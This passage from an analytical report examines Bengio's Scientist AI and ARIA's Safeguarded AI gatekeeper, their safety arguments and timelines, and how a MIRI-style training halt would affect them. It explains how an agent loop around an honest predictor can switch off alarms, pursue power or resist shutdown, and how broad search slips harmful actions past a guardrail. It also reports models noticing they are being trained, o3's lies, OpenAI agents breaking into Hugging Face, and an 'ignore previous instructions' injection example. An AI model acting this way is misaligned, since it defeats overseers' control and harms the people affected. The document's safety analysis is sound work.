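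For the second condition, they suggest examining the measurements available to the training process, such as the slope and curvature of the loss. If these measurements could pick out a harmless stand-in for the dangerous Predictors, training might also find the dangerous ones. In April 2026 Bengio told Wiblin that adding noise to training would help secure the guarantee. The July paper lists the effect of noise as a topic for future research.

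### Who labels the claims?

The labelling software exists only as a set of requirements. Wiblin suggested that ordinary language models could record who said what and make a first list of accepted facts, with some human oversight, and Bengio agreed that this was the plan for an early version. The first Predictor would then learn from labels produced by ordinary language models, the kind of AI it is meant to replace.

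Bengio expects a small percentage of wrong labels to make little difference. That is plausible for random errors, but consistent ones could do more damage. If the software recorded as fact everything a drug regulator announced, the Predictor would never have to account for the regulator's reasons for announcing it. Bengio and colleagues leave the problem of attacks on the labelling software to future work.

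The paper avoids deciding whether "torture is wrong" is a fact or an opinion by recording only that a certain person said it. People can accept that record whatever they think about morality. The paper doesn't claim that the Predictor will find the moral truth.

This works for the training data, but the guardrail still needs a description of harm. Bengio sees an advantage over designs that need a mathematical formula for harm, because the Predictor can weigh several readings of an ordinary sentence and become more cautious when they disagree. Someone must still choose that sentence, and he and his colleagues admit that a definition of harm strong enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem alone. They say theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, but the guardrail is what protects the public from the system.

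The labelled facts, mostly from mathematics and science, are mainly meant to teach the Predictor what a factual statement looks like, so that people can use the same form to ask about politics or psychology. Wiblin thought this might generalise well or fail completely. Bengio expects any failure to show up as uncertainty. But the Predictor might learn that, in politics, "X is true" means "well-informed people say X", and then report opinion with confidence. Bengio and colleagues think training would penalise this hidden meaning because it would explain the data less well, but they regard that as a hypothesis to test.

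### What experiments could refute

Several of the assumptions could fail in an experiment:

| Assumption | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual statements keep their meaning in every field | Reword and translate questions, and include contradictory statements | The probabilities don't fit together |
| Facts are the main explanation for claims | Read the causes the Explainer proposes | Most are about who repeated whom |
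| Dangerous Predictors are rare at a given loss | Train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones | The search finds many |
| Training doesn't favour dangerous Predictors | Try to identify a stand-in for them from the slope and curvature of the loss | The attempt succeeds |

As of late 2026, there was no known published experiment testing these assumptions on a trained Predictor. LawZero proposed experiments when it announced the safety paper in July, but reported no results. Its online list of research omits that paper, so it may omit experiments too.

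The list does include one experiment with language models, by Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero. They disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a particular sentence, either by switching off part of the activity or by adding random noise. They then asked the models which sentence it was. All the models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy, and they could learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers sometimes switch off part of a model's activity during training, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained. This is a reason to worry about ordinary AI, but it doesn't show whether a Predictor would be honest.

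Bengio described two more relevant experiments to Wiblin. In one, LawZero would train a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch on labelled data and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same texts. In the other, it would continue training a larger existing model by the new method and see whether deception falls as training goes on. The second would be cheaper and give a more capable model, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply.

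Bengio said LawZero had already found that even a little extra training on any data lowers the benchmark scores of most open models, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. If a model scored lower after Scientist AI training, researchers would need to train a copy of the original model on unrelated data to find out whether the new method caused the drop. Either experiment could show that the method makes models more honest, but neither could confirm a probability as small as 10⁻⁸⁴⁹.

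### How a predictor becomes an agent

A program that rates chess moves is not a chess player. Add a few lines of code that always play the top-rated move, and it becomes one, although the part that does the rating hasn't changed. The same trick works with a general Predictor:

1. The program lists some possible actions.
2. It asks the Predictor how likely each action is to achieve the goal.
3. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
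4. It adds the result to the context and starts again.

Suppose a company wants its server to raise no security alarms before Friday. The Predictor gives a 70 per cent chance of success for installing a patch, 85 per cent for moving to a newer server, and 99 per cent for switching off the alarm. All three answers are honest, and the program switches off the alarm because that option has the highest chance of success. A careless employee who relied on the Predictor's estimates would do the same.

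With a more ambitious goal, the program might select actions such as acquiring money or preventing a shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Consequence-invariant training doesn't prevent this, since the Predictor only predicts which actions would work.

The guardrail may block such actions, but a program that searches widely will find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail passes one in 1,000 harmful actions, and its mistakes are independent, a program that proposes 3,000 different harmful actions has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Bengio calls the fully adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail will be perfect.

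### The agentic Scientist AI

In his launch post, *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio said the aim was a "completely non-agentic" AI without memory. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that he envisaged more capable systems built on top of the honest core. In April he told Wiblin that an agent was the next step after the guardrail, and that he could have explained better how his design relates to agency.

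Under the new plan, a single network would answer both which action to take and how likely that action is to cause harm. Developers would train the two abilities together and avoid pushing the agent towards actions where the guardrail's estimate of harm is uncertain. The agent would learn practical skills, such as using a web page, from records of what people or other agents did and what happened next, so it wouldn't need the trial and reward of reinforcement learning.

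Joint training deals with the risk that an agent learns to get around a separate guardrail. But if the network wrongly rates a chemical as harmless, it may both propose using the chemical and approve the proposal. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding partly independent controls to Scientist AI, which would help with such shared errors.

The plan also has to satisfy consequence invariance, but training an agent to prefer actions that are likely to succeed seems to violate it. Developers may be able to avoid this by training the network to estimate how probable an action is given that the goal was reached and nobody was hurt, which would still be a prediction. Whether the safety argument would still hold depends on details that Bengio did not give in the interview.

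He claimed there that the same kind of mathematics gives the agent an exponentially small chance of achieving a harmful goal that is hard to reach. No published proof or experiment for the agent was known by late 2026. In July, LawZero described agents built on the Predictor as current research.

"Non-agentic" therefore describes only part of the planned product. LawZero's overview of Scientist AI says agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system is able to do), and that the design limits the last two. The program around the agent would restore both. A Predictor that only answers people's questions could still be called non-agentic, but a guardrail attached to another company's agent would be part of an agentic system. Bengio told Wiblin that even the guardrail's choice to accept or reject an answer is "a kind of agentic thing".

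### What the guarantee leaves out

The safety theorem does not protect against people who misuse an honest Predictor. A thief could remove the guardrail and ask which mutations would make a virus spread faster, and the Predictor's accuracy would help him. Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control, because he believes he has found a way to prevent loss of control.

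Honest mistakes are also outside the theorem. A doctor might need only one slightly wrong answer to give a patient a fatal dose.

Outsiders may also try to trick the system. Labelling offers some defence, because the Predictor would treat "ignore previous instructions" on a web page as something the page's author wrote, not as an order. Bengio and colleagues expect this to help but leave a full defence to future work. They also analyse only one Predictor at a time, so the theorem doesn't cover the damage several could do together, even if each kept within its own limit.

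## How much time do these programmes say they need?

Neither design is finished. Researchers have given quite a few dates since 2023, mostly for a demonstration or a first product. Hardly any are for when a halt could safely end.

### What each date is for

Dalrymple was working on his idea before ARIA's programme existed. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Kolly and Segerie wrote with his help in 2023, explains it (davidad is his online name). The plan worked much like the gatekeeper workflow he later designed for ARIA, but its world model was far more ambitious. AI models close to human level would write the world model, drawing on some two million scientific papers. Developers would then use the proven system to end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody else's unsafe AI could do irreparable damage.

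The roadmap assumed everything would go as fast as possible. Small experiments would take place in the third quarter of 2023 and the first projects inside AI companies in the fourth. The companies would jointly promise to invest more in late 2024 or 2025, or by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium to build the system would form by 2029. The choice of 2029 was political, because people who favour rapid progress would feel that a later date was slowing them down. The roadmap gives no date for finishing the system.

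Kolly and Segerie estimated that the major labs would have to agree not to build larger models for at least a year, and for longer if the simulation took a lot of computing power. They listed this among their criticisms of the plan. The stop would have to come when AI was already very close to human level, and the plan could fail quickly if AI reached that level early or one major lab refused to join.

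The plan would save time by relying on simple safety rules, which Dalrymple thought might only need to hold for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. He hoped to find rules against catastrophes as simple as an 80-decibel limit, which protects people's hearing without any theory of music. Kolly and Segerie thought relying on such rules for decades could be risky, because the system would have so much influence.

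Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors gave a vaguer forecast when they presented guaranteed safe AI in 2024. They wrote that, with enough effort, it might be possible on a "moderately short time scale".

Dalrymple was more specific in ARIA's thesis that year. By the end of the programme, he wanted a demonstration of an AI system that outperformed existing operations in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, and would be worth billions of pounds in full use. His larger aim was to protect humanity from rogue AI well enough that people could safely release the full potential of superhuman agents. He set a limit of less than 15 years for this, because he thought rival powers would agree to wait only if the wait was short enough. The model he used to check this assumed 10 years. Like MIRI's "decades", neither figure is based on an estimate of how long the work would take.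 If the 10 years began when the programme ended, they would run until the end of 2037.

Bengio's dates for Scientist AI are looser. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he was increasingly confident it could be done "in a reasonable number of years". He hoped it would make a difference before other companies' AI became powerful enough to do terrible harm. In April he told Wiblin that the "coming year or two" would take a lot of engineering, and that more staff and computing power would speed it up. He acknowledged that the work might come too late, but said the stakes made it worth trying without a guarantee. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't help anyone decide how long a halt should be.

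| Who gave the date | Time | What should exist or happen by then |
|---|---|---|
| Kolly and Segerie, 2023 | Late 2024 or 2025, at the latest 2028 | A joint promise by AI companies to invest more |
| Kolly and Segerie, 2023 | 2029 | An international consortium to build the system |
| Kolly and Segerie, 2023 | At least a year without larger models | Training of the system |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | A "moderately short time scale" | Guaranteed safe AI in some form |
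| Dalrymple, 2024 | End of the ARIA programme, now late 2027 | A demonstration in one narrow field |
| Dalrymple, 2024 | 10 years in his model, under 15 as a condition | The end of the danger period |
| Bengio, to Goldman, January 2026 | "A reasonable number of years" | AI without hidden goals |
| Bengio, to Wiblin, April 2026 | The "coming year or two" | Engineering and a stronger demonstration |

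These forecasts are less independent than they look, because Bengio co-authored the 2024 framework paper and ARIA named him scientific director of Safeguarded AI.

### Progress on the 2023 roadmap

About two years after the *Bold Plan* was published, one of its two authors reviewed its progress. Dalrymple had done much better than expected at finding money and allies. ARIA had funded his programme, and he had published the framework paper with several famous co-authors. The reviewer counted this as nearly reaching the third stage, although AI companies had not made the formal agreement that the roadmap called for.

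Of the four early projects he checked, one was under way, with a large team of mathematicians at ARIA developing a language for world models. He saw little value in a special effort on the second, because ordinary language models were already learning to write formal models. Nobody had done the other two, one of which was a toy version of the whole method, set in a video game like Super Mario. He argued that someone should have built this by then if it was simple, and that people ought to know if it was not. The lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending such designs to policymakers. He still admired the plan but thought it would probably not happen in time.

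Another reader of the *Bold Plan* also wanted small prototypes early, because he expected them to fail. He doubted that anyone could build a provably safe robot factory this way, and he rejected Dalrymple's estimate that the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. ARIA later invited proposals for testing a gatekeeper in a video game.

### How ARIA changed course

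Safeguarded AI started in mid-2024 with three parts. Some teams would build software for writing world models and checking proofs. A new organisation would do the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. A third group would apply the results in industry.

In June 2025 ARIA offered £18m to a single nonprofit for the programme's machine learning work, which would begin in early 2026. The designers of the modelling language would deliver a full specification in September 2026, the programmers would finish their software in September 2027, and the industrial teams would have products or real pilots by the end of 2027. This left three or four months between the finished software and the products or pilots, so a short delay could have pushed them past the end of the programme.

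Some outsiders expected results much sooner. Traders on *Will a gatekeeper be deployed in the real world by EoY 2025?*, a small play-money betting market, at one point put the chance that an industry with real customers would be using a gatekeeper by the end of 2025 at 66 per cent. ARIA did not plan even to choose its final industries until July 2026. The traders may have been counting on somebody else's gatekeeper, or have bet before ARIA published its dates.

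ARIA never awarded the £18m. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November. Over the previous 12 months, every new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do, showed the same trend. He now thought many of the abilities he had wanted to pay for would soon appear in ordinary models.

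Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably turn down every applicant. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that they could stop so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed. The chief executive approved the decision on a call.

His reasoning holds up well for proof search, where AI has improved rapidly without ARIA's help. It is less convincing for controllers that are easy to verify, because AI companies have little commercial reason to train them.

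In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of its industrial applications. Teams from the first phase could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extending a few of the best. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and had built mathematical models of those chains.

Dalrymple also wanted the industrial projects to demonstrate a much safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot service. A safer way does little good if people can get equally dangerous AI elsewhere, and the plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA concluded that the rapid advance of frontier AI had proved this assumption false.

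Dalrymple announced his departure in April 2026 and became a technical adviser. Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him as director. Her revised thesis followed in May. In it, ARIA said it had also changed course because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would instead work on making society more resilient, and the £18m would go towards better tools.

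The first target is cybersecurity. In the November interview, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose data once travelled on dedicated wires and now goes over the internet. Software also gives quicker feedback than physical systems, and he thought the programme had less time to make an impact. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had led HACMS, the DARPA programme that tested verified software on a helicopter. By late 2026 ARIA was taking proposals on a rolling basis from teams that would build verified security software in eight-week sprints, with a separate team attacking each result.

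The programme is still due to end in late 2027. The 2024 plan would have ended with an AI system doing valuable work in industry under a proven limit on its risk, but the new plan should instead produce verified security software and an open-source toolkit. Ammann expects other people to develop the most important applications after the programme ends, and she may still open another call for applications in 2027. One of her open questions is whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030", which matters because AI that sabotaged its work would be less useful for building the tools.

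ARIA abandoned the gatekeeper because AI was advancing quickly and countries were unlikely to agree, not because someone had built one and it had failed. A halt would change both conditions, although it would not recall dangerous models already downloaded. Someone who favours a halt could therefore reasonably argue for reviving the original plan, but they would lack the industrial demonstration that was supposed to show, by the end of 2027, that the method works.

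### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple has also come to think that ordinary alignment is going much better than he had feared. In July 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at under 5 per cent, down from between 70 and 80 per cent in 2022.

He thinks models pick up a general sense of good and bad from human writing, and that training them on a written set of principles strengthens it. He thinks rewarding a model for whatever passes an automatic check weakens it, and he blames this kind of training for the lies told by OpenAI's o3. For years he asked each new model questions meant to test its wisdom. The answers disappointed him until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4 began to do well.

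This is weak evidence for anyone else, as Dalrymple acknowledges when he calls it so empirical "that I can't even transfer the evidence". A model that had only learned what thoughtful people like to hear would give the same answers. This objection appears in the episode's introduction, which Anthropic's AI model Fable 5 wrote. The introduction also includes a disclosure that Fable 5 had a conflict of interest, because Dalrymple had praised it.

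Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic methods for using weaker, trusted AI to oversee stronger AI had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. His claim is about particular methods, and it gives much less reason for confidence than an estimate of 5 per cent would.

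Dalrymple no longer believes in a general slowdown either. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he thinks a deal to slow down stopped making strategic sense once China set out to end its dependence on foreign chip-making machines. He thinks the United States and China could still agree to restrict misuse, for example by keeping the most capable models behind filters instead of releasing them for anyone to download.

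He still wants the tools that ARIA is funding, including an early-stage database of proofs called Kolm, and expects usable versions by the end of 2027. But he now imagines well-behaved AIs using them to prove things to one another, so that they can form a coalition against rogue AI. If he is right about alignment, a halt has less to offer than its advocates think. Otherwise, the danger remains and the gatekeeper proposal has lost its best-known supporter.

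### How the dates compare with the pauses

The pauses AI companies made in 2026 were all short or open-ended. In July, around the time of Dalrymple's optimistic interview, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause, to last until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

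These pauses gave the companies time to tighten their own controls but were far too short for building a different kind of AI. In two weeks, a quarter of one ARIA sprint, a team might verify part of a single security component.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked in September 2026 for an extra year or two. The engineering Bengio described to Wiblin would take about that long, and the extra time would cover the last 15 months of ARIA's programme. If both went well, the result would be a stronger demonstration of Scientist AI and some verified security software, but probably not a finished replacement for frontier models.

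The *Bold Plan* also asked for at least a year, but that year would start only after an international consortium had formed and AI models could write the world model. A year starting in late 2026 would mostly be spent on preparation.

Longer halts would leave more time for the work. Scher and colleagues thought five years might reduce the risk substantially, which is half the ten years in Dalrymple's model. Larsen's proposed slowdown of about a decade would match the model but, unlike 15 years, would leave no margin for delay. The 20 years in *A Narrow Path* is longer than either. But the 15 years was a limit on how long rival powers would wait, so nobody knows whether the work could be finished in that time.

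A halt might also slow the work. ARIA asked applicants for the £18m to predict how far they would get in two years with help from general improvements in AI, "assuming no slowdown". It then cancelled the award because it expected improved AI to do much of the work. Kolly and Segerie also relied on models near human level to write the world model. If a halt froze AI at the level of late 2026, researchers would keep models that are already good at writing proofs, but people might have to do more of the world modelling themselves. They would no longer be racing against ordinary AI, but dates based on its continued progress could be much too early.

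## Could the work be done under the rules of a halt?

Both programmes need time, but they also need to train AI, which a halt restricts. How much of the work could go ahead therefore depends on what training the rules allow.

MIRI's draft treaty measures training in FLOP (floating-point operations), the arithmetic operations that make up a training run. It bans any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers need permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. A model that exists before the treaty takes effect may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

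MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the ceilings are low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to make a dangerous AI, and because current models are already strong. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty would ban training another model on that scale.

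### Would existing models be enough?

Much of the work on guaranteed safe AI could be done without new training. The toolkit in ARIA's 2026 thesis is ordinary software. Today's proof software was designed for people, and ARIA wants a database where many AI agents can try different proofs at once. The database would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof. Engineers could build it with existing models.

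When ARIA dropped its own model-building, it expected many of the abilities it needed "to come online soon by default". Some have arrived. The models of late 2026, for example, are good at writing proofs about software. World models are harder, but Dalrymple's original workflow required only roughly human ability from the AI that drafts them. A freeze in late 2026 might therefore leave researchers with good enough drafting models, though it is still unclear whether those models can describe an electricity grid well enough for engineers to rely on the description.

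If they can't, researchers could fine-tune them. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token, which is a word or part of one. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level where the treaty requires permission.

A halt would hurt ARIA in a less direct way. ARIA planned to give its toolkit away so that AI companies would train their next models on it, and those models would then make the toolkit more useful. Under the treaty, companies could give each existing model at most 10²³ FLOP of further training, and the cycle would end there.

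The treaty also assumes that existing models are safe to use. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. If a model could automate a substantial part of AI research, they say, a treaty would have to control its use too, and inspectors would find that much harder to verify than a ban on training. By May 2026, ARIA's thesis claimed that AI agents could write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Agents that capable would greatly help ARIA, but a halt might have to restrict them for the same reason. An inspector might also struggle to tell whether agents were designing a verifiable controller or doing forbidden AI research.

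### What the research ban covers

The draft restricts research as well as training, because better methods would let developers build stronger AI with the same computation. The restrictions cover improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the computation it needs. A technical body would class each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, and researchers could do controlled work under monitoring. Member countries could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research.

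Research on particular applications would stay unrestricted, so ARIA's work on a grid controller or a verified firewall should be allowed. It is less clear whether its toolkit would be. A proof checker gives an AI feedback that is hard to game, which ARIA thought could make its tools "invaluable" to companies training new models. A regulator could reasonably see the toolkit as a safety tool or as a better way to train general-purpose AI.

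A halt would be a bigger obstacle for Scientist AI, because it is a new way to train general-purpose AI. Bengio has suggested to Wiblin that it might even be more capable than ordinary AI, since it learns what is true and not only what people would say. Greater capability would help him persuade companies to adopt it, but would also be a reason to prohibit the research under the treaty.

Training runs above 10²² FLOP also have to use techniques from an approved list. Inspectors would treat a novel method as evidence that somebody had done restricted research. LawZero would therefore have to get its method approved before training anything of moderate size, and could support its case only with small experiments.

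### LawZero's money and its two routes

LawZero launched with more than 15 researchers and donations from the Future of Life Institute, the investor Jaan Tallinn and others (LawZero 2025). By April 2026 it had raised about $35m. It hopes to reach hundreds of millions with government support, but a Predictor on the scale of a frontier model would cost billions. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from government pressure, but that pressure might be harder to resist if a government provided most of its funding.

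Its two routes, training a small model from scratch and adapting a larger existing one, fare differently under the treaty. The table estimates the small Predictor's compute with the six-operations rule and leaves out the Explainer, which would raise the total.

| Activity | Training computation (FLOP) | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Using existing models to write proofs and world models | None | Allowed, unless the models can automate AI research |
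| Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | No permission needed for the run |
| Training a 10-billion-parameter Predictor on 150 billion tokens | 9 × 10²¹ | No permission needed for the run, but the research may be restricted |
| Training the same Predictor on 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²³ | Needs permission and an approved method |
| Adapting OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | Up to 10²³, or 2% of its original training | Needs permission and an approved method above 10²² |
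| Training a Predictor on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |

The early experiments are therefore possible if the technical body does not prohibit the research. Developers now often train models of around 10 billion parameters on trillions of tokens, so a fair comparison with an ordinary model of that size would probably take enough computation to need permission. Adapting an existing model takes less computation but loses the mathematical guarantee.

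Money would matter less under a halt than it does now. At the price Scher and colleagues give, $5m of chips could complete the largest legal training run in about ten weeks, so LawZero could already afford the chips. It would need billions of dollars only if it got an exemption from the limit on training runs.

A legal Predictor might still be fairly capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that had held since DeepSeek-V3 came out at the end of 2024, a developer in late 2026 could match that model with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A Predictor that learned as efficiently as ordinary AI could then reach a similar standard within the ceiling. But as a guardrail it would have to judge agents built on the much stronger models of 2026, which may have learned about dangers that the Predictor has not. The research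 ban is also meant to stop the efficiency trend, so developers could not count on closing the gap later.

A halt would make it easier for Bengio to get the staff and computing power he wants. He told Wiblin that the leading companies are too busy competing to consider a different recipe. Under the treaty, those companies would have chips they could no longer use for large training runs. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, and many of them would need new jobs. They point to a centre set up in 1994 to give former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work, so that nobody would hire them to build weapons. LawZero and ARIA could employ AI researchers in the same way, unless the technical body had prohibited the work.

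### Other rules, other answers

*A Narrow Path* and ControlAI's later campaign rely more on licences. The first measures in *A Narrow Path* include laws against developing AI that people cannot control. Those laws could in principle allow a design with a convincing safety case from the start, but the plan leaves safe-by-design engineering until the international institutions are in place.

A policy brief for ControlAI's later campaign would require a licence for any data centre or cloud provider above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 100 H100 chips. At full speed, 100 such chips would take about four months to reach the MIRI ceiling. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Developers who build on an approved model would also need a licence, but they would get it automatically if they didn't significantly increase the model's capabilities. The automatic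 licence would suit LawZero's plan to adapt an existing model, as long as the result is more honest without being much more capable.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a far higher ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, with registration for runs above 10²⁵. Developers could train a Predictor on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 without registering it. But they could scale up ordinary AI just as far, so Scientist AI would gain less from the restriction.

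Aguirre's total also includes the computation used to prepare the training data and, if another AI produced the data, the computation used to make that AI. Scientist AI's total would therefore include labelling, because language models would label its data. Reading or writing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it. If the labelling model were as large as the Predictor and rewrote every document at about the same length, labelling would add about two-thirds to the computation used for training, and the computation used to make the labelling model would count too. The MIRI draft counts only computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so LawZero could label any amount of data without adding to its total.

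### Would anyone grant an exemption?

The MIRI draft does allow some runs above its ceiling. Its technical body could authorise them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, unless the US or China vetoed the decision. Most of these examples are narrow products, whereas Scientist AI is general by design, since people should be able to ask it about any statement.

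The draft defines superintelligence by ability, as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A powerful Predictor inside a simple program that acts on its answers might therefore meet the definition, even though the Predictor has no goals. LawZero would also need separate favourable decisions on its training run and its research, because an exemption for a training run does not lift the research ban.

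The council would have good reasons to hesitate. An exempt project would have both a large working cluster and a newly trained general-purpose model, a combination that a halt is meant to prevent. The draft also lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings, which could deliver 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. If the model fit in the chips' memory, someone who stole it could secretly give it as much extra training as the treaty allows for any existing model.

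The thief might not need to train the Predictor at all. He could ask it which of ten changes to a training method would produce the most capable agent, and an honest answer would save him nine experiments. Bengio worries about people who want AI to replace humanity. They could remove the guardrail or just tell the AI to "fend for yourself". The Predictor uses the same knowledge of how to build agents when it helps design safe AI, so its developers can't remove that knowledge without losing one of its main uses.

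Dalrymple gave a similar warning about guaranteed safe AI in 2024. He expected the programme's machine-learning work, if it succeeded, to "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents. The method would make an AI keep to whatever specification it was given, and the people affected might have no say in writing it. A government could specify that a surveillance system must never miss a dissident. The verification tools could also help attackers, because they find bugs where a program breaks its specification, and an attacker could exploit such a bug before the owner fixes it.

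### Secure sites and joint laboratories

Dalrymple proposed dividing the work into public and confidential parts. The proof checker and the language for world models would be public, so that rival countries could check one another's certificates. Staff at a secure site would do the machine learning under strict confidentiality agreements, and they would protect most inventions as trade secrets because patents would reveal them. A board would decide on each publication, model release and offer of outside access, and its sole mission would be to make sure that benefits substantially exceeded risks.

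This allows release in stages. The board could first let a few industrial partners use a system that stays on the site's own computers, and cut them off if something went wrong. It could not take back a model that people had downloaded. Dalrymple wanted to avoid irreversible spread, at least at first.

The treaty would make secrecy difficult, though. Anyone who wants to train above 10²² FLOP has to show the technical body all the code and data, and inspectors from the US and China must be on site to approve the run. The inspectors are not allowed to take data away, but they could remember an algorithm. The site could therefore keep its methods from criminals and smaller states, but it might not be able to keep them from the US and China, the two countries most able to use them.

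Secrecy also makes it harder to end the halt, because scientists outside the site have to be convinced that the new AI is safe. Guaranteed safe AI partly solves this, since outsiders can check a certificate without seeing how it was found, although they would still need to see the world model. Scientist AI offers no comparable check, so somebody has to examine the Predictor's training and everyone else has to trust that person's report.

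A joint international laboratory would at least let the rivals examine the work together. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as a substitute for a halt, because an international body would know no more than companies do about aligning advanced AI. They mention a globally monitored project only as a possible condition for lifting the restrictions. LawZero, however, would need one while the restrictions were still in force. The draft already contains much of what such a laboratory would require. For any training run above 10²² FLOP, the technical body may ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour look worrying.

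Bengio would still be concerned about who controlled the laboratory. He told Wiblin that power over very strong AI should not rest with one or two companies or governments. The treaty's council would start with two governments, and any government it admitted later would also get a veto over the exemption.

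## How good must a safe design be for rival powers to choose it?

A halt that allows work on a safe design has to suit at least two governments, and either might decide it would gain more by breaking the rules and building ordinary AI. Dalrymple uses game theory in an appendix to the 2024 ARIA thesis to work out when neither would break the rules.

In his model, two powers choose at the same time between the safe design and ordinary AI. One of them wins the race, and the AI it built either causes an accident or does what its makers intended. An accident is worth 0 to both powers. Winning with ordinary AI that works is worth 1, and every other outcome falls in between.

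| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Risk of an accident if the winner built the safe design | 0.6% |
| Risk of an accident if the winner built ordinary AI | 50% |
| Chance that the safe side wins against a rival with ordinary AI | 5% |
| Chance of winning if both choose the same | 50% |
| What the loser keeps if the winner's ordinary AI works | 10% of the winner's value |
| What the loser keeps if the winner's safe design works | 99% of the winner's value |
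| Discount rate | 5.33% a year |

The discount rate was the US central bank's interest rate at the time. Dalrymple defends the 50 per cent accident risk as the least confident guess. If the truth could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, a guess of 50 can be wrong by at most 50 points, and any other guess could be further off. This reasoning assumes no knowledge of the risk, so it provides no evidence about AI.

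### What waiting costs

The safe design earns less than ordinary AI for T years, until it has made the world safe enough to release superhuman agents. During those years it yields only a share a₀ of what ordinary AI would, which is its interim return. After that it yields everything. A pound next year is worth g = 1/1.0533 of a pound today, so the share of ordinary AI's total value that the safe design retains is

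a = a₀(1 − g^T) + g^T

Dalrymple's main case has T = 10 years and a₀ = 16.9 per cent. At his discount rate, the first ten years hold 40.5 per cent of all the value there will ever be, and the years after them hold the other 59.5 per cent. The safe design gets 16.9 per cent of the first part and all of the second:

a = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66

Each payoff is an average over who wins and whether there is an accident:

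- If both choose the safe design, each gets 0.994 × (0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.66) ≈ 0.66.
- If one power chooses the safe design and its rival races, it gets 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.66 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08.
- The rival, racing alone, gets 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × 0.66 ≈ 0.51.
- If both race, each gets 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.28.

| Own choice | Rival chooses the safe design | Rival chooses ordinary AI |
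|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

### Two stable outcomes

A power that expects its rival to hold back gets 0.66 by holding back too and 0.51 by racing, so it does best by holding back. Mutual restraint is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. But a power that expects its rival to race gets 0.28 by racing and 0.08 by holding back, so it does best by racing. Mutual racing is therefore also an equilibrium, even though it gives each side less than half of what mutual restraint would.

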